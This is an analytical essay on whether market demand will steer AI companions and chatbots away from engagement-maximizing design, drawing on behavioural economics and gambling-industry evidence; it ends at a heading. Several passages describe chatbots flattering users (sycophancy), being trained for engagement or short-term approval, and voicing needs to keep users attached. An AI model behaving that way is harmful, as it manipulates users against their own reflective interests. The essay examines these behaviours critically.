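# Will Consumer Demand Steer AI Companions Away from Engagement-Maximizing Design?

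## What would it mean for demand to steer AI companions?

AI companions are chatbots that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, are built for this purpose. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general-purpose chatbots that people use mainly to get things done, though many users also confide in them. A company can design either kind to hold users' attention for as long as possible, or to leave them glad, on reflection, that they used it. Often one design does both. The dispute is over whether, when the two aims conflict, customers' choices will reward the company that gives up some attention or the one that keeps it.

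Researchers disagree about what counts as an AI companion. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, include only products that companies market for friendship, romance and wellbeing. They exclude general-purpose models because the financial incentives behind those models are "markedly different". Their definition is a reasonable way to define a market, but it leaves out most of the people who talk to a chatbot for company.

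### How many people use chatbots for company

The best single figure comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a trial. In the previous twelve months, 33% had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT accounted for most of this (68%), and 5% had used software built for companionship.

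American figures vary with the wording of the question. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the figures were 20% and 7%, compared with 2% and 1% among people 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 27% of adult internet users, but its definition includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement. Of that group, 20% had turned to a chatbot when lonely and 9% had used one for romantic chat. ChatGPT was again the usual choice; 83% had used it in the past six months, compared with 8% for Character.AI.

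So the typical person seeking company from a chatbot is an occasional user of an assistant sold for other purposes. Whatever pushes assistants towards or away from holding users' attention therefore matters at least as much as what happens to companion apps.

### Superstimuli

One reason to doubt that people's choices will serve them well is that a chatbot could be a superstimulus, an artificial stimulus that triggers a natural response more strongly than the thing the response evolved for. The idea comes from the study of animal behaviour. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In work published in 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, to see how the chicks' response changed. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip,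 which hardly resembled a gull. It drew 26% more pecks than a realistic plaster head, according to the Alaskan newspaper Peninsula Clarion.

Nobody is certain why. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a bill as a crouching chick sees it, from below. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested that explanation on a related species and found little support for it. She found some evidence that the rod shares features with food that chicks favour, but could not rule out that the response is an accident of the chick's nervous system. Her thesis also makes two points that matter when people apply the idea to technology. Animals prefer stimuli exaggerated in a particular direction, but not necessarily without limit, and the chicks' pecking changed quickly with experience, so a superstimulus need not be irresistible or stay attractive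 forever.

The features usually suggested as setting chatbots apart from other objects of attachment are that they are always available, agree without limit and have no needs of their own. De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that companions combine features no other object of attachment has all at once: a friend is empathetic but sometimes asleep or critical, while a pet is available but cannot follow what someone tells it. People interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in relationships with AI companions, described some of these relationships as largely one-sided, with almost all the attention on their own needs.

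But the description fits real products only loosely. Many companion characters do voice needs, and De Freitas thinks this helps keep users attached, because users feel responsible for a character they believe is distressed. Not everyone enjoys endless agreement, either. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 35% of companion users said their bot at times agreed with them too much. In Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), the chief executive of Nomi called sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) the hardest problem in companion AI. A user in the same article said her AI husband "isn't afraid to tell me no".

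The definition also requires a comparison with human company, and the evidence on that is mixed. De Freitas reviews a study in which Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member. But he also reports that a companion relieved loneliness only about as well as a human stranger did. In another experiment he describes, daily texting with a chatbot reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. When the American companion users were asked whom they would rather talk to in general, 59% chose friends and family and 11% chose AI. Chatbot company therefore doesn't look like the red rod for most people, though it might for a minority.

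### Choosing now and judging later

Present bias can lead people to choose badly even without a superstimulus. They give extra weight to what happens now, so what they choose in the moment departs from what they planned. For example, someone decides on Sunday to stop chatting by eleven each night. At eleven on Tuesday, another half hour of chat seems worth more than the sleep, but on Wednesday morning the Sunday plan seems right again. Their preference changes only because of how near the chat and the sleep are.

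Economists divide people with this bias into naive users, who do not foresee it, and sophisticated users, who do and can plan around it. Sophisticated users may want a commitment device, such as a spending limit or an app blocker, to restrict their own later choices. Naive users see no reason to want one, so companies can sell these devices only to sophisticated users.

Psychologists and neuroscientists also distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the theory that addictive drugs make some people's dopamine systems lastingly more sensitive, so that they want the drug more without liking it more. The British trial mentioned above set out to test whether anything similar happens with chatbots.

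Present bias is easy to confuse with wanting something without liking it. A present-biased user may enjoy every minute of a late-night conversation and suffer for it the next day, so a rating collected at the end of the chat would be high and sincere. A user who wants the conversations without liking them is disappointed but comes back anyway. A rating might detect this second problem, but a count of messages or minutes would detect neither, since it goes up in both cases.

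### How to tell what people endorse

Reflective endorsement is a user's judgement that their use was worth it, made with time and information and outside the moment of use. Knox and colleagues make a related distinction between immediate desires and desires about what to desire. In their example, handing a cigarette to someone who craves one but wants to stop smoking serves the immediate desire and works against the other. Endorsement is hard to observe, and each available measure fails in a different way.

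The obvious method is to ask people afterwards whether they regret the time or are grateful for it. This is easy and gives consequences time to show, but the answers come from people the product has already influenced. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that human preferences are neither stable nor formed independently of the AI, although research on making AI follow them has tended to assume both. After a year with a companion, a user may judge the year by standards that the companion helped to form. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* describes a case that could be read either way. Earlier research had raised the concern that people replace a therapist with an AI companion, or lose the motivation to look for one, but the participants did not voice this concern and saw their relationships as suited to their mental health needs.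 They may be right, but their gratitude cannot settle the question, because it would look the same if the relationship had changed what they thought they needed.

Choices made in advance avoid some of that. A researcher can ask users on Sunday to set next week's limit, or to pick between a blunt and a flattering version of an assistant for the coming month, and then hold them to it. But a user setting the limit doesn't know that Thursday will bring a bereavement or a bad quarrel, and may misjudge how it will feel. If the user tries to override the limit on Thursday, the reason could be present bias or a sensible response to what happened.

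Asking people to pay for a feature that restricts them is a stricter test of whether they want it, since those who pay presumably mean it. But a naive user, who doesn't expect to need the limit, will offer nothing, so an offer of zero could come from someone with no problem or from someone with a large problem they haven't noticed. What people will pay also depends on their income and on whether their phone already offers a similar limit for free.

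The difficulty of measuring what users want reflects a disagreement about which of their preferences should count. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a theoretical paper on platform design, models a user as an impulsive self and a long-run self with inconsistent preferences, and treats the long-run self's preferences as the "actual" ones. This is reasonable because the long-run view includes costs that the user overlooks in the moment but will have to bear, such as lost sleep or neglected friends. Still, it is an assumption, and what users want on reflection doesn't automatically take priority over what they want in the moment. Someone who is lonely at two in the morning can get real relief from a companion, even if they had planned not to use it when they weren't lonely on Sunday afternoon. Shame, among other things, can also distort reflection. One respondent to the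 American survey called the idea of AI being anything personal "abhorrent", and a user surrounded by people who share that view might disown conversations that did some good.

A gap between what people do and what they later say is evidence of a conflict, but it doesn't by itself show which should take priority. What people say on reflection deserves more weight when they knew the relevant facts and their judgement holds steady over months. It deserves still more when measures with different flaws agree, as when someone regrets last month's use, sets a limit for next month and pays to have it enforced.

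### How demand reaches a model

People's wishes influence a chatbot in two ways. One is the ordinary market, in which people buy, stay or leave, and the company watches its revenue and its retention (the share of users still using the product after a given time). These measures are imprecise because a cancellation reflects a subscriber's judgement of the price, memory, voice and personality together, and the company has to guess which of them caused it.

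The other way demand can steer companions is through training. In preference training, developers adjust a model so that it produces the responses people rate or choose more highly. The reward signal, the number that training pushes the model to increase, may come from such ratings, from user behaviour or from another model that predicts either. It can also be close to a plain measure of engagement, such as messages sent, minutes spent or days returned. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement metrics. Training acts on individual replies, so it can shape a model's manner far more finely than cancellations can. But it also favours short-term approval. As Kirk and colleagues observe in the British trial, developers typically train models for approval in brief, isolated exchanges, and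 people then use them for months.

The routes can conflict. A customer might give high ratings to flattering replies for half a year and then cancel because the assistant flatters. The company would then have hundreds of ratings in favour of more flattery and one cancellation, which it may never explain. It can decide to discount those ratings, but whether it does depends partly on whether it expects flattery to lead to cancellations.

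Muldoon and Parke expect the market for companion apps to fail. They describe an engagement–wellbeing paradox, in which a developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness that its product promises to relieve. They grant that building something users value partly aligns developers' interests with users' interests. We need evidence on how far those interests align, and the optimistic and pessimistic answers lead to different predictions.

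| What to look at | If demand favours products people endorse | If demand favours engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Users who regret their use | They cut back, cancel or switch | Many go on using and paying |
| Where revenue comes from | Mostly customers who are glad of the product | Disproportionately heavy users who wish they used it less |
| A company makes its product less engaging | It keeps its customers or gains new ones | It loses them to rivals, or reverses the change |
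| Tools that limit use | People seek them out and companies compete to offer them | Few people pay, and those most at risk rarely do |
| Ratings given during use | They broadly match later judgements | They favour replies that users later disown |

The table omits high usage because it would be expected whether or not demand steers design. A product improvement forced by a lawsuit or a new law also doesn't count as evidence that demand steers design. The answer may differ between products. Someone who pays for an assistant to finish work can tell fairly clearly whether it did, and can easily switch to a rival. A lonely user of a companion app will find the product harder to judge, and leaving means giving up the companion.

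## When does competition reward products people endorse?

Economists usually describe the conflict between Sunday's plan and Tuesday night's choice with the beta-delta model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. At the moment of choosing, a person values an option as

value = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is what the option gives them now, u₁ is what it gives them one period later, and so on. Costs enter as negative numbers. Delta (δ) is ordinary patience: if it is 0.99, each period of waiting takes 1% off the value. Beta (β) is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now, and it applies only once, however long the wait. A person with a beta of 1 has no present bias. Most work on the subject follows a 1997 paper by David Laibson, who drew on a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak, as Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) explain in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*.

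On Sunday, beta shrinks Tuesday's chat and Wednesday's tiredness equally, because both lie in the future. By Tuesday night it shrinks only the tiredness.

Suppose a user with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1 is choosing between two companions. Companion A is gripping and keeps users up late, while Companion B is pleasant and lets them log off.

| | Enjoyment | Cost one period later | Value in the moment | Value one period ahead |
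|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion A | 10 | 12 | 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 | 0.5 × (10 − 12) = −1 |
| Companion B | 4 | 1 | 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 | 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 |

The user picks A when choosing in the moment. When choosing one period ahead, the same user picks B, and would rather have no companion than A. The products and the user's information are the same both times, so only the timing of the choice determines which company wins. A company that sells access by the night will find more demand for A, while one that sells next month's access, and can hold the user to that choice, will find more demand for B.

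This happens only if the bias is fairly strong. A user chooses A in the moment only if beta is below 6/11, or about 0.55. At a beta of 0.6, A is worth 2.8 in the moment and B is worth 3.4, so a mildly biased user would choose B at any hour.

Choosing ahead also does little good if the user can undo the choice later. Suppose one app contains both personalities and a button to switch between them. A fully naive user thinks she will have a beta of 1 on the night, so she expects to value A at −2 and B at 3 and to leave the button alone. On Sunday she therefore values this app at 1.5, the same as an app with only B, and chooses whichever is slightly cheaper. On the night, she presses the button and switches to A. A sophisticated user foresees this, values the two-personality app at −1, and would pay extra for a version without the button.

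Many people presumably fall somewhere between the two. In 1999, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described such people as partially naive, meaning that they know they have some present bias but underestimate it. In this example, someone whose true beta is 0.5 but who believes it is 0.6 makes the same mistake as someone who believes it is 1, because both expect to choose B. A small error can therefore do as much harm as a large one. It can also lead people to choose the wrong restraint, which, as John argues in *When Commitment Fails*, can leave them worse off than if they had none.

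### What companies do with buyers who misjudge themselves

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-control*, worked out which contracts make the most money from partially naive customers. They separate investment goods, such as gym visits, which take effort now and bring benefits later, from leisure goods, such as credit card spending, which are pleasant now and have drawbacks later. A profit-maximising company charges less than its cost for each use of an investment good and more than its cost for each use of a leisure good. For both, it makes switching hard and collects fees late, because customers misjudge how much they will use the product and how likely they are to let the contract renew. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that contracts in seven industries, including gambling, credit cards and mobile phones, fit these predictions. In their model, present bias harms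 customers only if they are naive.

A companion that someone uses for pleasure late at night is a leisure good by this definition. Under the theory, we would expect companies to charge little at the start, charge a lot for extra use and make leaving awkward.

The best-known evidence that people misjudge themselves in this way comes from gyms. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs for three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 averaged 4.3 visits a month. They paid more than $17 per expected visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit and saved them about $600 over their whole membership.

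A flat gym fee makes each visit free, so some people who know they might otherwise skip the gym may pay more for it as encouragement to go. But members on monthly contracts, who could cancel at any time, were 17% more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year than members who had committed to a year at the start. That difference is explained by people putting off cancelling, not by encouragement to exercise. AI companies have the same difficulty interpreting renewals, since a subscription that renews each month may belong to a satisfied customer or to someone who hasn't got round to cancelling.

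An honest rival may not win these customers over by telling them about their mistake. Gabaix and Laibson explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, which studies add-ons whose prices buyers overlook, such as printer ink. Suppose, hypothetically, that two companion apps each cost $10 a month per user to run. The first charges $5 and sells extras that bring in another $10 a month from each user who doesn't see them coming. Half of its users don't, so the app takes in an average of $10 a user and breaks even. The other half avoid the extras with a little effort, which they would pay $1 to be spared. The rival charges $10 with no hidden extras and advertises the truth about the first app's extras. But anyone who understands the advertisement now knows how to use the first app for $5 and a dollar's worth of effort, so they stay with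 it, and the rival has paid to educate people who don't buy from it.

Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing" and find that it persists under strong competition, even when advertising is free. Sarver (2024) points out in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture slides on the model, that competition may drive profits to zero and still leave the wasteful contracts in place.

The argument depends on educated buyers having an easy way to avoid the hidden charge. People can avoid buying ink or virtual gifts once they know the price, but knowing that companion A is designed to prolong conversations does not help a user with a beta of 0.5 to stop and avoid losing sleep. Once informed, that user wants companion B, and its maker gains a customer. A rival should therefore find it easier to compete against a hidden pull on people's self-control than against a hidden price, provided that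 users realise the warning applies to them.

Many people won't foresee their own lapses in self-control, and competition can then favor products that exploit those lapses. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) models lenders who compete for present-biased borrowers by offering cheap terms to anyone who repays quickly and charging large penalties to anyone who delays. Borrowers who underestimate their bias expect to repay quickly, so they borrow too much, then delay and pay the penalties. A lender that dropped the penalties would have to raise its basic rate, which would make its loans look more expensive to these borrowers. As evidence that real borrowers behave this way, the paper cites research on payday loans, in which most borrowers default, but only after paying a good deal to postpone it. Borrowers who foresaw the default would have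 saved that money by defaulting sooner.

Companies do even better if they can tell who is naive. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, show that a company that knows this is more willing to create waste to exploit customers' mistakes, even when it faces competitors. A chatbot company could learn a lot of this from its logs, which record when users sign off and how often they stay long after telling the companion they had to go.

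### The case for the market

All of this assumes that people misjudge themselves. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) showed how much apparently compulsive behaviour can arise without this mistake. In their model, a rational person follows a consistent plan to get the most out of life over time. A good is strongly addictive if past consumption greatly increases how much of it a person wants now, and a rational person takes this into account before starting. For such goods, some levels of consumption are unstable, so a small change can lead to a large increase over time or a rapid fall to zero. The theory also explains why some people quit "cold turkey", which looks from outside like a struggle for self-control.

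Similarly, a contented user might spend steadily more time with a companion because one that remembers two years of conversation is more useful than a new one. In the beta-delta model, a rational addict has a beta of 1. They value A at −2 and B at 3 whether they choose on Sunday or at eleven on Tuesday, so a company gains nothing by choosing when to approach them. If they keep using a companion heavily, they do so because they think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

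Evidence from smokers only partly supports this view. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) found that higher prices would reduce smoking, and that in the long run more addicted smokers respond more to price than less addicted ones. This fits the theory and is hard to reconcile with the idea that addicts cannot help themselves. But he also found that younger and less educated people behave much more short-sightedly than older and better educated people, and young people turn to chatbots for emotional support most often. The economist Makris also objects that people often don't fully know how addictive a product will be for them. Their plans can therefore be perfectly consistent but based on a wrong guess about themselves. The theory also implies that nobody has a reason to pay for help cutting down.

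Reputation and repeat purchase could correct users' wrong guesses about a product. People take out a mortgage only once or twice in a lifetime, but a companion user makes the same choice every night and sees the result the next morning. After a week with companion A, she knows that its 10 units of enjoyment come with 12 units of harm. She can leave, warn her friends and write a bad review, which gives a company that hopes to be in business for years a reason to care.

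Learning from experience works well when the harm arrives quickly and has an obvious cause, as with tiredness but not with friendships that lapse over two years. Learning about the companion also differs from learning about oneself. In the standard model, a fully naive person is certain of being patient tomorrow, so every late night should show them that they are wrong. Chatterjee and Garrett suggest a more realistic mistake, in which a person expects some patient days and some impatient ones but overestimates how many will be patient. No single late night contradicts that belief, because the person expected occasional late nights. A user could therefore dismiss many late nights as exceptions before noticing how common they are.

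In the same model, when people correctly predict how patient they will be, competing companies still offer worse terms to those who take their rewards early, but a regulator working under the same constraints could not make customers better off. So high charges for impatient customers are not by themselves evidence that anyone is being fooled.

Companies may also restrain use without advertising it. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) observes that private institutions use many "forcing mechanisms" that help people with self-control, as a boss or a teacher does, but do not market them. An AI company could likewise train its assistant to end late conversations without advertising that it does so.

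*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) offers a surprising defence of the market by showing that a long contract can almost remove the harm from naivety. Its first example has three periods and a fully naive customer, again with a beta of 0.5 and a delta of 1. He hands a company his income, worth 1 in total, and the company pays him spending money in return. He gets 0.30 in the first period. In the second, he can either wait, receiving nothing until a payment of 1.85 in the third, or take 0.30 at once and only 0.09 in the third. He signs because he expects to wait, but when the second period comes he takes the 0.30. The company pays out 0.68 and keeps 0.32, and the offer of 1.85 costs it nothing because he never takes it.

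Competition returns that profit to the customer, but his present bias still distorts when he spends the money. A long contract reduces the harm. In each period he expects to make a sacrifice, then puts it off until the next. His spending stays smooth until the final period, when he can put it off no longer and has too little left. That period matters a great deal in a three-period contract but hardly at all in one with several hundred, so a customer with a long contract ends up almost as well off as someone with no present bias. A later *Corrigendum* (Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023) confirms the theorem but adds that the market may have no equilibrium to which it applies. This can happen if there is a limit to how much satisfaction spending can bring and the customer is rich enough, because a company can then always do better by promising still more in the future.

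Gottlieb and Zhang identify several cases where the result fails, and some of them apply to chatbots. It fails when customers can sign with more than one company at a time, because they can use one contract to get around the limits set by another. A chatbot user can do this by opening another app. It fails when companies don't know how present-biased each customer is. It also fails for unpleasant tasks, because people put off a little of the work each day, expecting to finish tomorrow, and keep acting on their short-run preferences however long the contract lasts. Cutting down on a companion seems more like an unpleasant task than like spending an income. And if the company rather than the customer has the bargaining power, the timing of spending is still right in the long run, but the customer ends up worse off than if he had refused the contract.

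Even the successful case depends on how one measures the loss. Chatterjee and Garrett treat the customer's impatience as a real preference and find that, by this measure, spending comes too late and long contracts do not remove the loss. Chatbot subscriptions also don't fix how much a user will chat each night for years ahead. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that naive customers always do badly under competition, but it gives little support for expecting companion users to do well.

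### When companies earn from attention

The customers in these models pay money. A free chatbot might instead earn money from users' attention, and competition can then have the opposite effect. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models a user who first decides which platforms to join and then divides her attention among them. Each platform chooses how addictive to be. Joining a more addictive platform benefits her less, but once she has joined, each extra minute there is worth more to her than a minute elsewhere. Platforms charge nothing and earn in proportion to the attention they get.

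Competition pulls each platform in two directions. It has to be good enough for her to join, since she could manage with the others, and this holds addictiveness down. Once she has joined, it can take minutes from its rivals by being more addictive than they are. Which effect is stronger depends on how much attention she has to spare. Ichihashi and Kim plot an example in which she gets 1 − e^−(a−d) from giving attention *a* to a platform with addictiveness *d*, and each unit of attention costs her 0.5. Solving it for one user with little attention to spare and another with twice as much gives these results:

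| Most attention the user can give | Addictiveness, one platform | User's net benefit, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's net benefit, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Busy users are better off with a monopoly because they already give it all the attention they have, so it gains nothing from being addictive. Two platforms would each have a reason to be addictive, to win a larger share of those users' time. Users with time to spare are better off with competition, since a monopoly can make its product more addictive to take up more of their time, until they are barely willing to join.

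If the model is changed so that a user can join only one platform, competing platforms set addictiveness to zero, because they have to attract her before she starts and have no rival to take time from afterwards. They also choose zero if the model is changed so that they charge a price that doesn't depend on use, though users are not always better off once they have paid. Romantic companions might come close to the first case if people want only one, but assistants don't, since many people keep several on the same phone. The model also predicts that when a feature makes a product both better and more absorbing, competition produces more of it and users gain.

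In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users recognize that a platform is addictive and may stay away to protect themselves, so platforms have a reason to limit addictiveness to attract them. Naive users would join anyway, which would give platforms less reason to limit it than in the model.

Other models of free platforms complicate this picture but don't reverse it. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) finds that as advertising becomes more profitable, a platform reaches more people but invests less in quality. Advertising makes it worth serving people who care little for the content, but the platform must then give its keener customers a better deal. That deal costs the platform more when the content is better, so it lowers quality to save money. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an example in which a rival to Instagram becomes so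 addictive that people open it less often but stay longer each time. Instagram may respond by showing fewer ads, which gives its users a better product for the moment, and they may also spend more time on it than before.

Good intentions would not be enough to avoid these results, because a company that wants to serve its users still has to find out what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan assume a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay. The user sees a series of items. Each is worth *v* to her while she still wants to be there, and the time it takes is worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that she still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that she carries on regardless, on impulse, as people do with crisps. They call *p* the "moreishness"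 of the content. If she visits at all, her expected session length and benefit are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose an item is worth 2 to her, the time it takes is worth 1, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. She looks at five items on average and gains 5. The company then tries two changes. The first keeps the content interesting for longer, raising *q* to 0.9, so she looks at ten items and gains 10. The second leaves *q* at 0.8 and raises *p* to 5/6. She again looks at ten items, but the last five are worth nothing to her, so her gain is 0. Both changes look like successes in the company's data because both double the length of her visit. But if the company raises *p* any further in the second version, her gain will turn negative and she will stop coming altogether, with no warning in the company's figures, which will have been improving until then.

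Time spent is a fair guide to benefit when all the content is about equally valuable and none of it strongly tempts people to keep going on impulse. Otherwise it can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse, because people also stay longer when a product takes longer to give them what they came for. Kleinberg and his co-authors give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that takes six messages to resolve a request it could have resolved in one also increases time spent without helping the user more.

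The company can learn more by asking people after a session whether it was worthwhile, and by checking whether they rate longer sessions better or worse. It can also track how many people come back. In this model, users correctly foresee what a visit will be like when they decide whether to make it, so a fall in the number of visitors suggests that fewer people expect a visit to be worthwhile. A fall in minutes doesn't support the same conclusion. Users who lacked this foresight would keep coming, so the company couldn't learn this from the number of visitors.

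### The conditions for demand to work

Based on these models, competition should favour companion B under five conditions. The first is that people choose in advance and cannot reverse the choice that night. This seems to conflict with another condition, easy exit, since a user who can leave at any moment can also switch to A at any moment. Delaying any change of personality until the next day satisfies both conditions. The user then compares A at −1 with B at 1.5 and stays with B, while someone who is truly unhappy with B can still be rid of it by then.

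Competition rewards products people endorse only if leaving is easy in practice as well as under the contract. Many gym members did not cancel even though they could at any time. People who leave an AI companion lose a shared history on top of the usual trouble of cancelling, which gives its maker some monopoly power even if it has many rivals.

People also need to be aware of their own bias, or even a choice made in advance will favour the cheaper app with the button. They can learn this from repeated experience, but slowly. They also need to be able to judge an app's quality before they commit to it, including any harms that build up over months, which no free trial will reveal. A trustworthy reviewer could help more here than an honest competitor, since the reviewer doesn't need the reader to buy anything.

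The remaining condition is that sellers' revenue should not rise with use. A company that earns from each message or minute has a reason to turn B gradually into A, even if its customers knowingly chose B in advance. A flat fee removes that reason, and may even make the company prefer shorter conversations, because every reply costs money to produce. But the company still has a reason to keep people subscribed. How it does so will depend on whether they stay because they are glad to have the product, are attached to it, or, like the gym members, haven't yet cancelled.

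## What does gambling show?

A gambling operator keeps a share of the money its customers bet, so its revenue rises with use. Competition is least likely to favour products people endorse when revenue depends on use in this way. In other respects, customers are well placed to influence operators, because they make the same choice repeatedly, see their losses within hours, and can open an account with a rival in minutes. If customers could push an industry towards restraint by taking their money elsewhere, there should be some sign of it in gambling.

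### Who supplies the revenue

Researchers have used two methods to measure how much gambling operators depend on a few customers. Some survey the public, use a questionnaire to identify people with gambling problems, and add up what those people say they spend. The Productivity Commission's *Gambling* (2010), the report of an Australian government inquiry, relied on surveys, as did a Connecticut study covered by CT Mirror (2024) and a Finnish one summarised in the systematic review *Gambling consumption and harm*. Other researchers use operators' own records. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) analysed transactions from 139,152 British accounts at seven operators over the year to June 2019, using records obtained for the Patterns of Play project.

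| Place and product | Group | Share of revenue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, gaming machines | Weekly players with gambling problems, about 95,000 people | About 40% | Surveys |
| Connecticut, sports betting | The 1.8% of residents with gambling problems | 51% | Survey |
| Connecticut, all legal gambling | The 1.8% of residents with gambling problems | 21.5% | Survey |
| Finland, all gambling | The 2.8% with gambling problems | 18.8% | Survey |
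| Finland, all gambling | The 4.2% who spent the most | 50% | Survey |
| Britain, online gambling | The 1% of accounts that staked the most | 37.4% | Operators' records |
| Britain, online gambling | The 5% of accounts that staked the most | 66.9% | Operators' records |

These figures differ partly because they cover different products. In Connecticut, people with gambling problems supplied 12.4% of lottery revenue, about a quarter of their share of sports betting revenue. Surveys also rely on gamblers' memory of their spending, which is poor. Forrest and McHale cite a study that asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost there in the previous thirty days. Only 4.1% came within 10% of the true figure.

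Operators' records avoid that problem, but because some customers win, one customer's losses can exceed the operator's total revenue. If one customer loses £80, another loses £20 and a third wins £50, the operator keeps £50, and the first customer has supplied 160% of it. To avoid such figures, Forrest and McHale ranked accounts by the total amount staked and calculated each group's share of revenue. These shares also depend on the period measured. At one Canadian online casino, the top 20% of players supplied about 80% of revenue in a single month but 92% over a year, because a month's records mix regular heavy players with people who had one expensive weekend.

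Records also show how much people lose, but not whether they can afford it or wish they had stopped. In the Finnish data, the 4.2% who spent the most included 46% of the people with gambling problems, but only 29% of these top spenders had gambling problems. Wilbur, a researcher on an American study of online gambling, told Christine Clark of the University of California, San Diego that much of the spending comes from wealthy "whales", while the people with the most problems are likely to be lower-income "minnows". The 37.4% in the table is therefore not an estimate of what British operators earn from people with gambling problems. However, a follow-up survey by NatCen, which ran Patterns of Play, found that customers who had spent more were more likely to have such problems.

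The British records do show that the business needs few customers. The top 20% of accounts supplied 89% of revenue and the bottom half supplied 0.5%. In a sample of 339 American companies from various industries, the top 20% of customers supplied an average of 67%. *New Study* (Rose, 2026) reports that the top 20% of US online casino players in a very large set of account records placed 95% of the money bet, close to the 97% in the British records for online casino games, slots and bingo.

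An AI companion can depend this heavily on a few customers if it sells messages, gifts or credits, but not if it charges everyone the same monthly fee, because then its heaviest user pays no more than its lightest.

### How design raises play

Critics accuse the makers of gambling machines and apps of using several features to prolong play, and experiments support some of these accusations better than others. The simplest of these features is speed. The Productivity Commission found that someone playing an Australian machine at high intensity could easily lose A$1,500 in an hour. In a 2006 experiment, Ladouceur and Sévigny gave occasional players a video lottery game with rounds of either 5 or 15 seconds. Those with the faster game played more rounds and underestimated the total by more, but they were no more likely to lose control of their time or money.

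A near miss is a losing result that looks almost like a win, such as two jackpot symbols with a third just above the line. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist Luke Clark and colleagues, volunteers found near misses less pleasant than ordinary losses but wanted to continue more after them. This happened only when they had chosen the winning symbol themselves. In 2020, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch tested whether near misses also make pigeons and people play longer, and found that they didn't in either case.

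The evidence is firmer for losses presented as wins. Modern slot machines let players bet on many lines at once, so someone who stakes $1 may get 30 cents back on one line. They have lost 70 cents, but the machine flashes lights and plays music as if they had won. Dixon and colleagues measured players' sweating and found in 2010 that these disguised losses excited people about as much as real wins. In a later experiment by the same group, players overestimated how often they had won, and replacing the music with a negative sound corrected the mistake.

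Betting apps can also use each customer's history to decide what to offer them and when, such as a free bet after they stop playing. In a Sacred Heart University poll (2026), 27.4% of American sports bettors said promotions had influenced them to open a new account. There is some experimental evidence that such offers increase betting. In a recent Australian trial, bettors assigned to opt out of operators' direct messages bet less than those who kept receiving them.

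VIP schemes, which give the heaviest customers bonuses, gifts and sometimes a personal account manager, are harder to assess. Operators choose customers who already bet heavily, so comparing VIPs with other customers reveals little about how the scheme affects them. The commercial motive is clear. PointsBet, an Australian bookmaker, told the stock exchange that 20 VIP customers accounted for over half of its rival Betr's net winnings in January 2025, according to Gambling Harm's *Betr Sportsbook Used Just 20 VIP Gamblers For Over Half Of Revenue*. PointsBet was resisting a takeover by Betr at the time and had reason to make Betr's business look fragile.

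### What sports bettors misjudge

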